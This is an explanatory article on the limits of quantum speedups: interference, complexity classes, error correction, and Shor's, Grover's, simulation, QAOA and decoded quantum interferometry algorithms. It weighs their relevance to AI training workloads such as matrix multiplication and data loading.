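# What quantum computing can and cannot speed up, and whether it matters for building advanced AI

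## What a quantum computer does, and what counts as a speedup

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and processes it by the rules of quantum mechanics. Yuri Manin, Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff proposed such machines in the early 1980s, and David Deutsch defined a general mathematical model of one in 1985. The idea drew little interest until 1994, when Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring large integers. Most encryption in common use relies on factoring or a related problem being hard, as de Wolf explains in the university lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019, last revised August 2026).

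In *Before we start on quantum*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of audiences who want to hear either that quantum computing will change everything or that it is a fraud. He gives a short list of its main known uses: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of today's encryption, and eventually some modest benefits for optimization, machine learning and other areas. Aaronson says some companies tell investors and governments that quantum computers will revolutionize machine learning, the method behind modern AI. Judging that claim requires knowing something about what a quantum computer does with information and what "faster" means.

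### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

An ordinary, or classical, bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and the weights are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude, so the squared sizes must add up to 1. Measurement also destroys the superposition. A qubit that has just given 0 is in the state 0, and its earlier amplitudes are gone.

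Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11) and therefore four amplitudes. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so n qubits have 2ⁿ, and fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵. Qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each qubit. For example, if 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2, each qubit on its own gives a random result, but the two results always agree.

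A quantum program is a sequence of gates, which are reversible operations on one, two or three qubits at a time. The Hadamard gate turns a 0 into a state with amplitudes of 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, and a 1 into a state with amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. The minus sign affects measurement results only once a later gate adds amplitudes together.

A small case of an early algorithm by Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani shows how. A black box contains a secret two-bit string. Given any two-bit string, it outputs whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. The secret has four possible values and each output is a single bit, so a classical computer has to use the box twice. A quantum computer can apply the box to a superposition of the four strings so that it flips the sign of the amplitude of every string whose output is "odd". If the secret is 01, the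 four amplitudes change as follows.

| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a Hadamard gate on each qubit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After one use of the box | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| After a second Hadamard gate on each qubit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A measurement just after the box would be useless, because all four strings would still have probability 1/4. The last pair of gates combines the amplitudes. The contributions to the reading 00 are 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. The four contributions to 01 are each 1/4 and add up to 1. This adding and cancelling is called interference, and it makes the measurement give the secret, 01, with certainty after one use of the box. The same circuit on n qubits finds an n-bit secret in one use, while a classical computer needs n uses.

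### Why it does not try every answer at once

A quantum circuit that computes a function f can act on a superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs, and after one pass the state contains f(z) for every input z. But a measurement returns only one random z with its f(z), and, as de Wolf remarks, a classical computer can do the same by picking a random z and computing f(z). Popular accounts often wrongly describe a quantum computer as trying all possible answers in parallel and picking out the right one. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, Aaronson treats this as the mistake from which the others follow. To do better than random sampling, the designer of an algorithm must make the wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which ones they are. Aaronson says researchers have managed this for factoring and some other problems only by exploiting special mathematical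 structure. Almost no expert expects it to work for something like the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest route through many cities.

Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, but that alone doesn't make a quantum computer powerful, because a probability distribution over n coin tosses also takes 2ⁿ numbers. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. Holevo's bound, a theorem that Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) cite in *The vast world of quantum advantage* to counter the textbook excitement about 2ⁿ amplitudes, limits what a measurement can retrieve from n qubits to about n classical bits. Hu, Li and Singh (2024), in *Investigating and improving student understanding of the basics of quantum computing*, tested students at a large American university after ordinary lectures and found that a common wrong answer was still that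 an N-qubit computer outputs 2ᴺ bits.

Many quantum algorithms estimate an average, and each measurement gives only one sample. Users therefore run the same circuit many times. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) calls these repetitions "shots". With plain sampling, halving the error takes about four times as many shots.

Getting data in can be just as slow. In March 2026 Aaronson debunked a widely publicized factoring method that would compute a long list of numbers on a classical computer and then load them all into a quantum state. The list is exponentially long, so both steps take exponential time, and the method can look efficient only on tiny examples.

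### What counts as a speedup

Theorists compare how the number of steps in quantum and classical algorithms grows with n, the size of the input in bits, because no single number describes how many times faster a quantum computer is. An algorithm that takes n² steps is polynomial, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is exponential. At n = 10, they take 100 and 1,024 steps; at n = 100, they take 10,000 and roughly 10³⁰. A quantum speedup is exponential if it replaces exponential growth with polynomial growth, and quadratic if it replaces N steps with about √N, as Grover's algorithm does for searching an unsorted list.

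Running times are usually written in a notation such as O(n²), which means "at most some constant times n²" and omits the constant's value. For quantum computers the constant is large, because each step is slow. A quantum computer is therefore slower than a classical one on small problems and faster only above a crossover size, which for a modest speedup may be larger than any problem people want to solve.

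A quantum speedup is measured against the best classical algorithm, and for most problems nobody can prove that the best known algorithm is the best possible. Several proposed exponential speedups disappeared after someone found a classical method that did about as well.

Inputs of the same size can also differ in difficulty. A worst-case proof shows that no fast classical algorithm solves every input, but the hard inputs may be rare. Huang and colleagues give the example of predicting local measurements on the output of a quantum circuit. Under standard assumptions, no fast classical method can do this for every circuit, but classical methods work for most circuits built from generic layers of gates. By contrast, a method for solving random instances of the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's work also covers, could be used to solve every instance, so typical instances are as hard as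 the worst ones. Huang and colleagues note that most known speedups larger than any polynomial lack comparable evidence that typical instances are hard.

In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), David Turturean, with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a general theorem about how much quantum algorithms can help on typical inputs. Suppose a quantum algorithm correctly answers a yes-or-no question on some fixed fraction of all possible inputs, after looking at only a few places in each. Then a classical algorithm can give the right answer on most of those inputs with only polynomially more looks. For yes-or-no questions, very large reductions in the number of looks therefore require inputs with some rare structure, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm detects. Blanc, Docter and colleagues point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*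 (2026) that the corresponding statement is false for search problems, where the output is more than a yes or a no. Also, "most inputs" means most strings of bits, and the data that people care about are seldom random strings.

Theorists call each look at the input a query. Query complexity counts only queries, which makes it possible to prove limits, as with the two uses of the black box above. But it is a poor guide to running time, because somebody has to build the box out of gates, and a classical programmer who can inspect the circuit may find the secret without using the box at all. Huang and colleagues, like de Wolf, warn that an exponential gap in queries does not by itself establish a gap in real computation.

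Researchers use the term "quantum advantage" when a quantum machine beats every classical one on any resource, and saving one resource doesn't necessarily save another. *Quantum information advantage based on Bell inequalities* (2026) describes an experiment that performed a sampling task with 12 qubits of memory. The minimum for a classical device is provably between 62 and 382 bits. The experimenters claimed no saving in time. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) proves an exponential saving in memory that would hold even if quantum computers were only polynomially faster than classical ones. Quantum devices can also reduce the data needed. According to Huang and colleagues, a device that stores quantum states from several experiments and processes them together can learn certain properties of physical systems from exponentially fewer experiments.

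Running an AI task on a quantum chip may not make it any faster. The company IonQ has promoted quantum computers for recognizing handwriting, but Aaronson sees virtually no basis for expecting them to scale better than classical computers on such a task.

### P, NP and BQP

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they require. P contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. "Is there a route through these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP because a computer can quickly add up the length of a suggested route. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

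BQP is the quantum counterpart of P. It contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on any given input. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired. BPP is the corresponding class for classical computers that can use random bits.

A quantum computer can do anything a classical one can with little extra work, so BQP includes BPP, which includes P. Most researchers believe that BQP is strictly larger than BPP. Their best evidence is factoring, for which decades of well-funded effort have produced no efficient classical method. A proof is a long way off because it would also show that polynomial memory can do more than polynomial time, which complexity theorists have tried to prove for decades without success. This follows because a classical computer can simulate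 any polynomial-time quantum computation in polynomial memory, though the simulation may take exponential time.

NP-complete problems appear to be hard for quantum algorithms as well as classical ones, as Blanc and colleagues observe, so few researchers expect BQP to contain all of NP. BQP may also contain problems outside NP. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved, in a black-box setting, that quantum computers can solve a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP. Aaronson had proposed the problem for this purpose in 2009. Factoring, as a yes-or-no question, is in both NP and BQP, and researchers doubt that it is NP-complete.

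### Errors, and why each step is slow

The description so far assumes perfect gates. Real gates act on physical qubits, such as small superconducting circuits or single atoms, and nearby electric fields or warm objects can act on these like an unwanted measurement and ruin the superposition. In a December 2025 keynote, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025), the physicist John Preskill said that current machines can run thousands of two-qubit gates, while a wide range of applications will need billions or trillions. Error correction makes longer computations possible by spreading the state of one logical qubit over dozens or even thousands of physical qubits. The machine then keeps measuring joint properties of small groups of them, for example whether an even or odd number are 1. These checks indicate where an error has occurred without revealing the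 amplitudes of the logical qubit, and a classical computer works out the correction. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, a computation protected in this way can be arbitrarily long. However, it needs many more qubits and runs more slowly, because a logical gate often has to wait for several rounds of checks. One round takes around a microsecond on some solid-state machines and around a millisecond on arrays of neutral atoms, compared with about a nanosecond for a step on an ordinary processor.

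### What AI development consumes

A large AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a long chain of matrix multiplications. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the training data. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) surveys where in this process a quantum algorithm might help.

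Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in both training and using AI models. The schoolbook method takes about N³ steps to multiply two matrices with N rows and N columns. Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at matrix multiplication because they can work on thousands of entries at once. Language models need further computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), attention involves a matrix with N² entries.

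The chips must also move these numbers between memory and processors. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, has 685 billion parameters by Gundlach and colleagues' count, or 685 gigabytes at one byte each. When a model writes text one token at a time, its processors repeatedly fetch parameters from memory and can spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

The training data for a large language model can come to 10¹³ tokens, and developers use further computation to group similar items, remove duplicates and choose what to keep. Nearly all of this data is classical, mostly text and images, and a quantum computer would have to load it before processing it.

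Developers also train a network under many different settings and keep the best. The largest such search in deep learning that Gundlach and colleagues know of had several hundred runs, which is a small number for a quantum search algorithm. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, adds searches over possible actions.

A quantum algorithm could speed up any of these computations only if loading the input and reading the output took less time than the algorithm saved. For matrix multiplication, reading the output alone is a serious obstacle, because the full product has N² entries and each measurement returns at most one bit per qubit.

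## The main quantum algorithms and the problems they speed up

The algorithms with the largest known speedups have short inputs and outputs, so they mostly avoid the delays from loading data and reading out results that hamper matrix multiplication. Shor's algorithm takes a single integer, 2,048 bits long for a common type of encryption key, and outputs its factors. A molecular simulation takes a list of interactions between particles and may output a single energy. In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who start from an important practical problem seldom find a quantum algorithm to solve it, because most such problems lack the special structure that a speedup needs.

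### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into finding a period. To factor N, it picks a number a that shares no factor with N and finds the period of the remainders that a, a², a³ and so on leave after division by N. These remainders eventually reach 1 and then repeat, and the length of the cycle is the period, r. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so r = 4.

Because aʳ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, N divides aʳ − 1. If r is even, aʳ − 1 factors into (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1), and unless N divides the second bracket, each bracket shares a factor with N other than 1 and N itself. In the example, a^(r/2) is 49, so the brackets are 48 and 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

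Some choices of a fail, either because r is odd or because N divides the second bracket. For N = 15, six of the eight possible choices work. Shor shows in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that a random choice works at least half the time for any odd N with two or more different prime factors. A classical computer can do every step quickly except finding r. For a 2,048-bit N, the period r may be about 2,000 bits long, far too large to find by listing remainders until they repeat.

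The quantum part uses two registers, or groups of qubits. For N = 15, the first register has eight qubits, enough for the numbers 0 to 255. Hadamard gates put it into an equal superposition of all 256 numbers, which serve as exponents x. The machine then computes 7ˣ mod 15 (the remainder when 7ˣ is divided by 15) into the second register for every x in the superposition. Repeated squaring keeps the number of multiplications close to the number of bits in the exponent.

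Suppose measuring the second register gives 4. The first register is now in an equal superposition of the 64 exponents that produce 4, namely 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. Measuring it now would give one of them at random and reveal nothing about the spacing between them. The quantum Fourier transform converts the spacing into something measurable. It sends each exponent x to a superposition of all readings c from 0 to 255. The amplitudes are equal in size, and the amplitude of each c has an angle of 360° × xc/256 in the complex plane.

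For any reading c, each of the 64 exponents contributes an amplitude rotated by 360° × c/64 from the previous one. If c is a multiple of 64, each rotation is a whole number of turns, so the amplitudes point the same way and add up. For any other c, they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. The possible readings are therefore 0, 64, 128 and 192, each with probability 1/4. Dividing the reading by 256 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the result is 1/4 or 3/4, the denominator is the period, 4. A result of 1/2 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and trying small multiples of 2 then finds 4. A result of 0 doesn't reveal the period, so the user runs the circuit again.

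Usually the period doesn't divide the size of the register evenly, so the peaks are slightly blurred. Shor uses the example of N = 33 and a = 5, where the period is 10. With the same eight qubits, the likely readings lie near multiples of 25.6. One of them is 77, and the nearest simple fraction to 77/256 is 3/10, whose denominator is the period. In general, the first register needs about twice as many bits as N for this rounding to be unambiguous.

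The Fourier transform itself needs few gates. On eight qubits, it acts on 256 amplitudes but takes only eight Hadamard gates and 28 two-qubit gates. Kammerlander and colleagues note that calculating the powers accounts for most of the computation in Shor's algorithm.

Shor estimated that factoring a number N takes (log N)² quantum steps, times some slowly growing factors. The best classical method for large numbers without small factors, the general number field sieve, takes about exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. By these formulas, going from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit numbers multiplies the classical work by about a billion and the quantum work by less than five.

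Better engineering is still advancing classical factoring records. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition used the number field sieve to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. This required about 4,900 GPU-days but no new algorithm, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports that the same method has also factored a larger number, RSA-896, on GPUs.

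The formula for the number field sieve's running time is an estimate that rests on unproved assumptions about how certain numbers factor. A bound that Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved in 1992 has square roots where the estimate has a cube root. In November 2026, Google published a paper in which its AI system Cogentic derives a bound with the cube root, as Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports. The constant in this bound is 105, compared with 1.92 in the estimate. According to the paper, Cogentic also wrote the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but Google had not yet released those files. An upper bound like this leaves open whether a polynomial-time classical method exists.

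Period finding also solves the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and gˣ in a system where powers eventually repeat. The best general classical attacks on the elliptic-curve version, which protects much of today's key exchange, take about √n steps in a system of n elements. This number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the key, so the quantum speedup is larger than for factoring.

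Mathematicians treat these as cases of the hidden subgroup problem, in which a function repeats under an unknown set of symmetries and the task is to find them. When the order of combining the symmetries doesn't matter, each measurement after the Fourier transform gives a simple equation about the hidden symmetries, and enough equations determine them. When the order matters, as with permutations, the measurements are much harder to interpret. Solving the problem for permutations would give a fast way to tell whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, but Kammerlander and colleagues cite proofs that straightforward Fourier methods fail in this case.

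Designers of newer encryption have turned to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its model Claude, for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The improvement appears only at enormous problem sizes. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that, according to a panel of cryptographers, running the algorithm for even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest keys in the current standards, and earlier attacks require much less computation.

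### Simulating molecules and materials

Feynman originally wanted a quantum computer to simulate quantum physics. In a common model of a molecule, each electron orbital (counted once for each of the two electron spin directions) is either empty or occupied, so a state of n such orbitals has up to 2ⁿ amplitudes. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing a state of 50 orbitals on a classical computer can take about 18 petabytes, and each additional orbital doubles that. A quantum computer needs roughly one qubit per orbital.

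Physicists describe the forces in such a system by its Hamiltonian, H, a matrix with 2ⁿ rows whose eigenvalues are the system's possible energies. Multiplying a state by the matrix e^(−iHt) gives the state after a time t. Simulating this evolution doesn't require writing out the full matrix, because H is a sum of terms that each involve only a few orbitals. For a molecule, the number of terms grows roughly as n⁴, and evolution under one term alone takes a small number of gates.

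Simulating H is difficult because all its terms act at once, and applying them one after another gives a result that depends on their order. The same happens when someone turns a book by 90 degrees about two different axes, but for very small turns the order makes almost no difference. The simplest simulation method therefore divides t into s short slices and applies every term once in each slice. The error in one slice shrinks with the square of its length, so the total error is proportional to 1/s. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that this method takes only polynomially many gates for systems in which each interaction involves only a few particles. Later methods need fewer gates, some by embedding H in a larger quantum operation.

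There is probably no efficient classical method for all such simulations. Theorists can rewrite any quantum circuit as the evolution of some physical system, so a classical method that worked efficiently for every system could also factor large numbers efficiently. But this argument concerns the hardest systems, and the ones chemists study may be easier.

A simulation on n qubits ends in a state with 2ⁿ amplitudes, but users can read out only a few properties of that state. One is the average value of a measurable quantity, such as the magnetization of a material. Estimating it to precision ε takes roughly 1/ε² runs with plain sampling, or a single run of a circuit about 1/ε times as long. Users can also estimate the distribution of the system's energy levels, which determines what a spectrometer would show, by sorting the levels into a manageable number of bins.

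Phase estimation is the standard procedure for finding a single energy. As a state with a definite energy E evolves, its amplitudes all rotate at the same rate, which is proportional to E. Phase estimation evolves the system for a superposition of durations, then applies the quantum Fourier transform to find this rate, much as Shor's algorithm finds a period. Estimating the energy to precision ε takes a total evolution time of about 1/ε. Algorithms for solving linear equations also use phase estimation.

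Chemists most often want a molecule's lowest energy, called the ground-state energy, because it determines the molecule's shape and how fast it reacts. Phase estimation gives this energy only with a probability equal to the overlap between the prepared starting state and the true ground state. If the overlap is 1%, the user needs about 100 runs, and if it shrinks exponentially with the size of the molecule, the speedup disappears. Finding ground-state energies is QMA-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the quantum counterpart of NP, and few researchers expect any computer to do it efficiently in every case. Kammerlander and colleagues call it an open question whether existing methods can prepare good starting states for the systems of practical interest.

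Classical approximations are also strongest on this problem. Many real ground states have little entanglement, so tensor-network methods can store them in compressed form. Several other methods give an upper bound on the energy that users can improve step by step. For chains of particles with a gap between the two lowest energies, a classical computer provably needs only polynomial time. Chemists often need only a rough answer, and density functional theory, a fast approximation based on electron density, can frequently provide one. The iron-molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to fix nitrogen has long been a standard target for quantum algorithms, and classical methods have recently made progress on it too.

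Simulating motion is harder for classical methods, because entanglement usually grows with time. Preskill's keynote on Quantum Frontiers gives the example of the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons hopping on a grid that physicists use to study high-temperature superconductors. Large tensor-network calculations describe its static properties reasonably well but its dynamics less well. Groups using Quantinuum and Google processors have simulated the dynamics on a 6 × 6 grid, with circuits of more than 4,000 two-qubit gates. Their results differ from those of approximate classical methods. The company Phasecraft argues that the quantum results are more trustworthy, but the grid is too large for an exact classical calculation to check them.

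Kammerlander and colleagues list only one type of simulation with specific known instances that look hard for classical computers and feasible for quantum ones. In this type, the quantum computer runs a system forwards, disturbs it, runs it backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. A 65-qubit experiment of this kind has gone beyond the known classical methods. It used random circuits, and researchers are still trying to link such measurements to a useful question, perhaps in magnetic resonance.

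### Grover's search and amplitude amplification

Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs only a fast test that recognizes a right answer among N candidates, so it works even on problems with no hidden pattern or physical law to exploit. The machine starts with an equal superposition of all candidates and repeats two operations. The first uses the test to flip the sign of the right answer's amplitude. The second reflects every amplitude about the average amplitude.

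With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. After the sign flip, the right answer's amplitude is −1/2 and the other three are still 1/2, so the average is 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about that average changes 1/2 to 0 and −1/2 to 1. A measurement then gives the right answer with certainty after one query, whereas a classical search may need three.

For larger N, we can draw the state as an arrow. At every stage the state combines the right answer with an equal superposition of all the wrong ones. The horizontal direction represents the wrong answers and the vertical direction represents the right one. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, with sin θ = 1/√N. The sign flip reflects the arrow in the horizontal axis, and the second operation reflects it in the line along its initial direction. Together they rotate the arrow by 2θ, because the two lines meet at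 an angle θ. After k rounds the arrow is at an angle of (2k + 1)θ, and the probability of measuring the right answer is sin²((2k + 1)θ).

For a million candidates, θ is about 0.001 radians. The arrow takes about 785 rounds, with one query each, to reach the vertical at π/2, or about 1.571 radians. A classical search needs 500,000 queries on average. Further rounds turn the arrow past the vertical, and after 1,570 rounds it is horizontal again and a measurement would almost never give the right answer. If M of the N candidates are right, the number of rounds needed is about (π/4)√(N/M).

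The square root appears because each round adds a roughly constant amount to the amplitude, and the probability is the square of the amplitude. No quantum algorithm that uses only the test can do fundamentally better. The rounds also have to run one after another, so dividing a search among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, compared with a hundred times faster for classical computers.

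Grover's algorithm is better suited to searching candidates that a computer can generate and test by calculation, such as possible encryption keys, than to searching a database, which is how popular accounts describe it. To speed up the search of a stored list, it would need QRAM, a proposed memory that a quantum computer could read in superposition. Without QRAM, reading a list of N items takes N steps, which eliminates the speedup.

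Amplitude amplification generalizes Grover's algorithm. Suppose an algorithm finds a right answer with probability p. A classical computer has to run it about 1/p times to find one. If a quantum computer can run the algorithm forwards and backwards without intermediate measurements, it can rotate the state towards the right answer in about 1/√p rounds. Grover's algorithm is the case in which the original algorithm just guesses, so p = 1/N.

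Amplitude amplification gives a faster algorithm when it is applied to a better classical one. In the k-SAT problem, the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these k statements is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, which Grover's algorithm reduces to about 1.41ⁿ. A classical random walk that Uwe Schöning analysed in 1999 solves 3-SAT in only about 1.33ⁿ attempts, and amplitude amplification reduces this to about 1.15ⁿ.

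A few problems allow more than a quadratic speedup. Kammerlander and colleagues describe tasks in which a weak overall signal is hidden in many noisy measurements. One example is dividing a network into communities when each link in the data joins several members. The known classical method looks for the leading eigenvector of a matrix with about n^ℓ rows, where ℓ is larger for fainter signals, and takes about n^ℓ steps. A quantum computer can use the data to prepare a starting state whose overlap with this eigenvector is about n^(−ℓ/2), far more than for a random state. Amplitude amplification then needs only about the square root of the inverse of that overlap, or n^(ℓ/4) steps, which is the fourth root of the classical number, apart from polynomial factors. Kammerlander and colleagues leave ordinary quadratic speedups out of their survey because the overheads of early error-corrected machines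 would often outweigh the gains.

### Optimization by annealing and QAOA

In an optimization problem, every candidate solution has a score, and the task is to find a candidate that scores well. Quantum annealing treats the score as an energy, so the best candidate is the ground state, the state with the lowest energy. The machine starts in an equal superposition of all candidates, which is the ground state of a simple Hamiltonian, and slowly changes that Hamiltonian into one that represents the problem. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its ground state and a final measurement gives the best candidate.

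How slowly a quantum anneal must run depends on the gap between the two lowest energies along the way. The usual guarantee requires a time of about one over the square of the smallest gap, and for hard problems the gap can shrink exponentially. Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026), in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, cite a proof that this approach has a superpolynomial quantum advantage on specially designed problems where the algorithm can examine the score only through a black box. They also cite a different kind of result for certain integer-programming problems. These problems have an RSA key built into them, so a quantum computer solves them by running Shor's algorithm. Neither result covers the scheduling and routing problems for which companies market annealers.

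The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann proposed in 2014, resembles quantum annealing carried out in a small number of steps. It also begins with an equal superposition. Each layer rotates the amplitude of every candidate by an angle proportional to its score, then mixes the amplitudes of candidates that differ in a few bits. With well-chosen angles, amplitudes add up on high-scoring candidates. A classical computer usually tunes the angles, two for each layer. QAOA can reach the optimum by imitating annealing, but this may take exponentially many layers.

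QAOA's early guarantees are no longer evidence of a speedup, because classical algorithms have better ones. The MaxCut problem is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning they run between the groups. For networks in which every node has three links, Farhi and colleagues proved that one layer of QAOA cuts at least 69% of the maximum possible number. A classical algorithm from the mid-1990s already guaranteed about 88% on every network. Farhi and colleagues also found a type of equation problem on which QAOA's guarantee beat every known classical one. Within months, a group including Boaz Barak and Ryan O'Donnell published a classical algorithm with a better guarantee.

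The best recent evidence for QAOA concerns random 8-SAT problems with nearly as many conditions as can be satisfied at once, which are the hardest for solvers. Kammerlander and colleagues report that the running time grows as 1.25ⁿ for a strong classical solver and 1.23ⁿ for QAOA with 14 layers, where n is the number of variables. Adding amplitude amplification to QAOA reduces this to 1.11ⁿ. On one estimate, the quantum computer would become faster than the classical solver at 179 variables, when the computation would take about 15 hours on 74 million physical qubits. These growth rates come from approximate analysis and numerical tests on smaller problems, and both methods are heuristics (methods without a guarantee).

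They also no longer describe the best known classical algorithm. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a classical algorithm that solves k-SAT in subexponential time for any fixed k, with a proof formalized in Lean. For large enough n, such an algorithm is faster than one whose running time grows as 1.11ⁿ or at any other exponential rate. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) explains that this algorithm and a similar one from Anthropic are purely theoretical. QAOA may therefore still be faster than practical solvers at realistic problem sizes, but the claim that its running time grows more slowly now applies only to the comparison with those solvers.

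### Decoded quantum interferometry

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) uses the Fourier transform, as Shor's algorithm does. Jordan, Shutty and colleagues introduced it in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Their simplest example is max-XORSAT. The input is a list of equations about whether sums of bits are odd or even. For example, x₁ + x₄ + x₇ = 1 means that the sum of those three bits is odd. There are more equations than bits, and the task is to satisfy as many equations as possible.

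Let f(x) be the number of equations that an assignment x satisfies minus the number it violates. DQI prepares a state in which the amplitude of x is P(f(x)), where P is a polynomial that is large when f(x) is large. A measurement is then likely to return a good assignment. Preparing this state directly looks difficult, but its Fourier transform, which here means a Hadamard gate on every qubit, is much simpler. If P has degree ℓ, the transformed state involves only combinations of at most ℓ equations. So the algorithm builds the simple state first:

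1. It prepares a superposition of ways to select up to ℓ of the m equations, with suitable weights.
2. It flips the sign of each selection whose right-hand sides add up to an odd number.
3. It adds up the left-hand sides of each selection and stores the result in a second register.
4. It erases the first register, which holds the selection, by working out from the second register what the selection was.
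5. It applies the Hadamard gates to the second register and measures it.

The fourth step is the hard one. If the selections stayed in the machine, they would act as labels and stop the amplitudes from interfering. Many selections give the same sum, and the machine has to identify the one with at most ℓ equations. This is the same problem as correcting up to ℓ errors in a message protected by an error-correcting code, which is NP-hard in general. But some families of codes have fast classical decoders, which a quantum computer can run as reversible circuits.

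The more errors the decoder can correct, the better the solutions. Suppose a random assignment satisfies a fraction b of the conditions, and the decoder can correct a fraction e of errors, with b + e at most 1. Then DQI satisfies on average a fraction

(√(e(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − e)))².

With no decoding (e = 0), the formula gives b. Researchers can test the decoder on a classical computer and then use the formula to calculate how well DQI would do on problems far too large for present quantum computers.

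DQI does best on optimal polynomial intersection, a form of curve fitting in arithmetic modulo a prime p. Each of p − 1 points has a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The associated codes are Reed–Solomon codes, which have had fast decoders since the 1960s. When half of all values are allowed at each point and n is a tenth of p, DQI finds a polynomial that takes an allowed value at 71.8% of the points. The best polynomial-time classical method that Jordan and colleagues found picks allowed values at n points, fits a polynomial through them exactly and leaves the other points to chance. It succeeds at those 10% of the points plus about half of the remaining 90%, or 55% in total. When n is half of p, DQI reaches 93.3% and the classical method 75%.

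On other problems, classical algorithms have matched or beaten DQI. Jordan and colleagues built a max-XORSAT problem with 31,216 variables and 50,000 equations, of which DQI would satisfy at least 83.1%. Simulated annealing, a standard classical heuristic, reached only 76.4% in the eight seconds that the decoder took, and needed 73 hours on five processor cores to match DQI. But Jordan and colleagues then wrote a classical program for this type of problem that reached 88% in seven minutes. *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Methods for Optimization* (2026) recounts Ojas Parekh's result on MaxCut. He showed that whenever the original DQI construction beats random guessing by a fixed margin on large networks, the structure that makes the decoding easy also lets a classical computer find the best cut exactly in polynomial time.

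This has not yet happened with polynomial fitting. The same survey describes classical Monte Carlo tests that matched DQI's scores on problems of limited size, but the time required appeared to grow exponentially. Kramer and colleagues have proved a quantum advantage for a related problem, in which each set of allowed values is exponentially large and an algorithm can get information about it only by checking whether a particular value belongs. In one version, DQI satisfies about 86% of the conditions, while any classical algorithm that reliably exceeds 65% by a fixed margin needs more than polynomially many queries. No such proof exists yet for ordinary polynomial fitting, where the sets are written out in the input.

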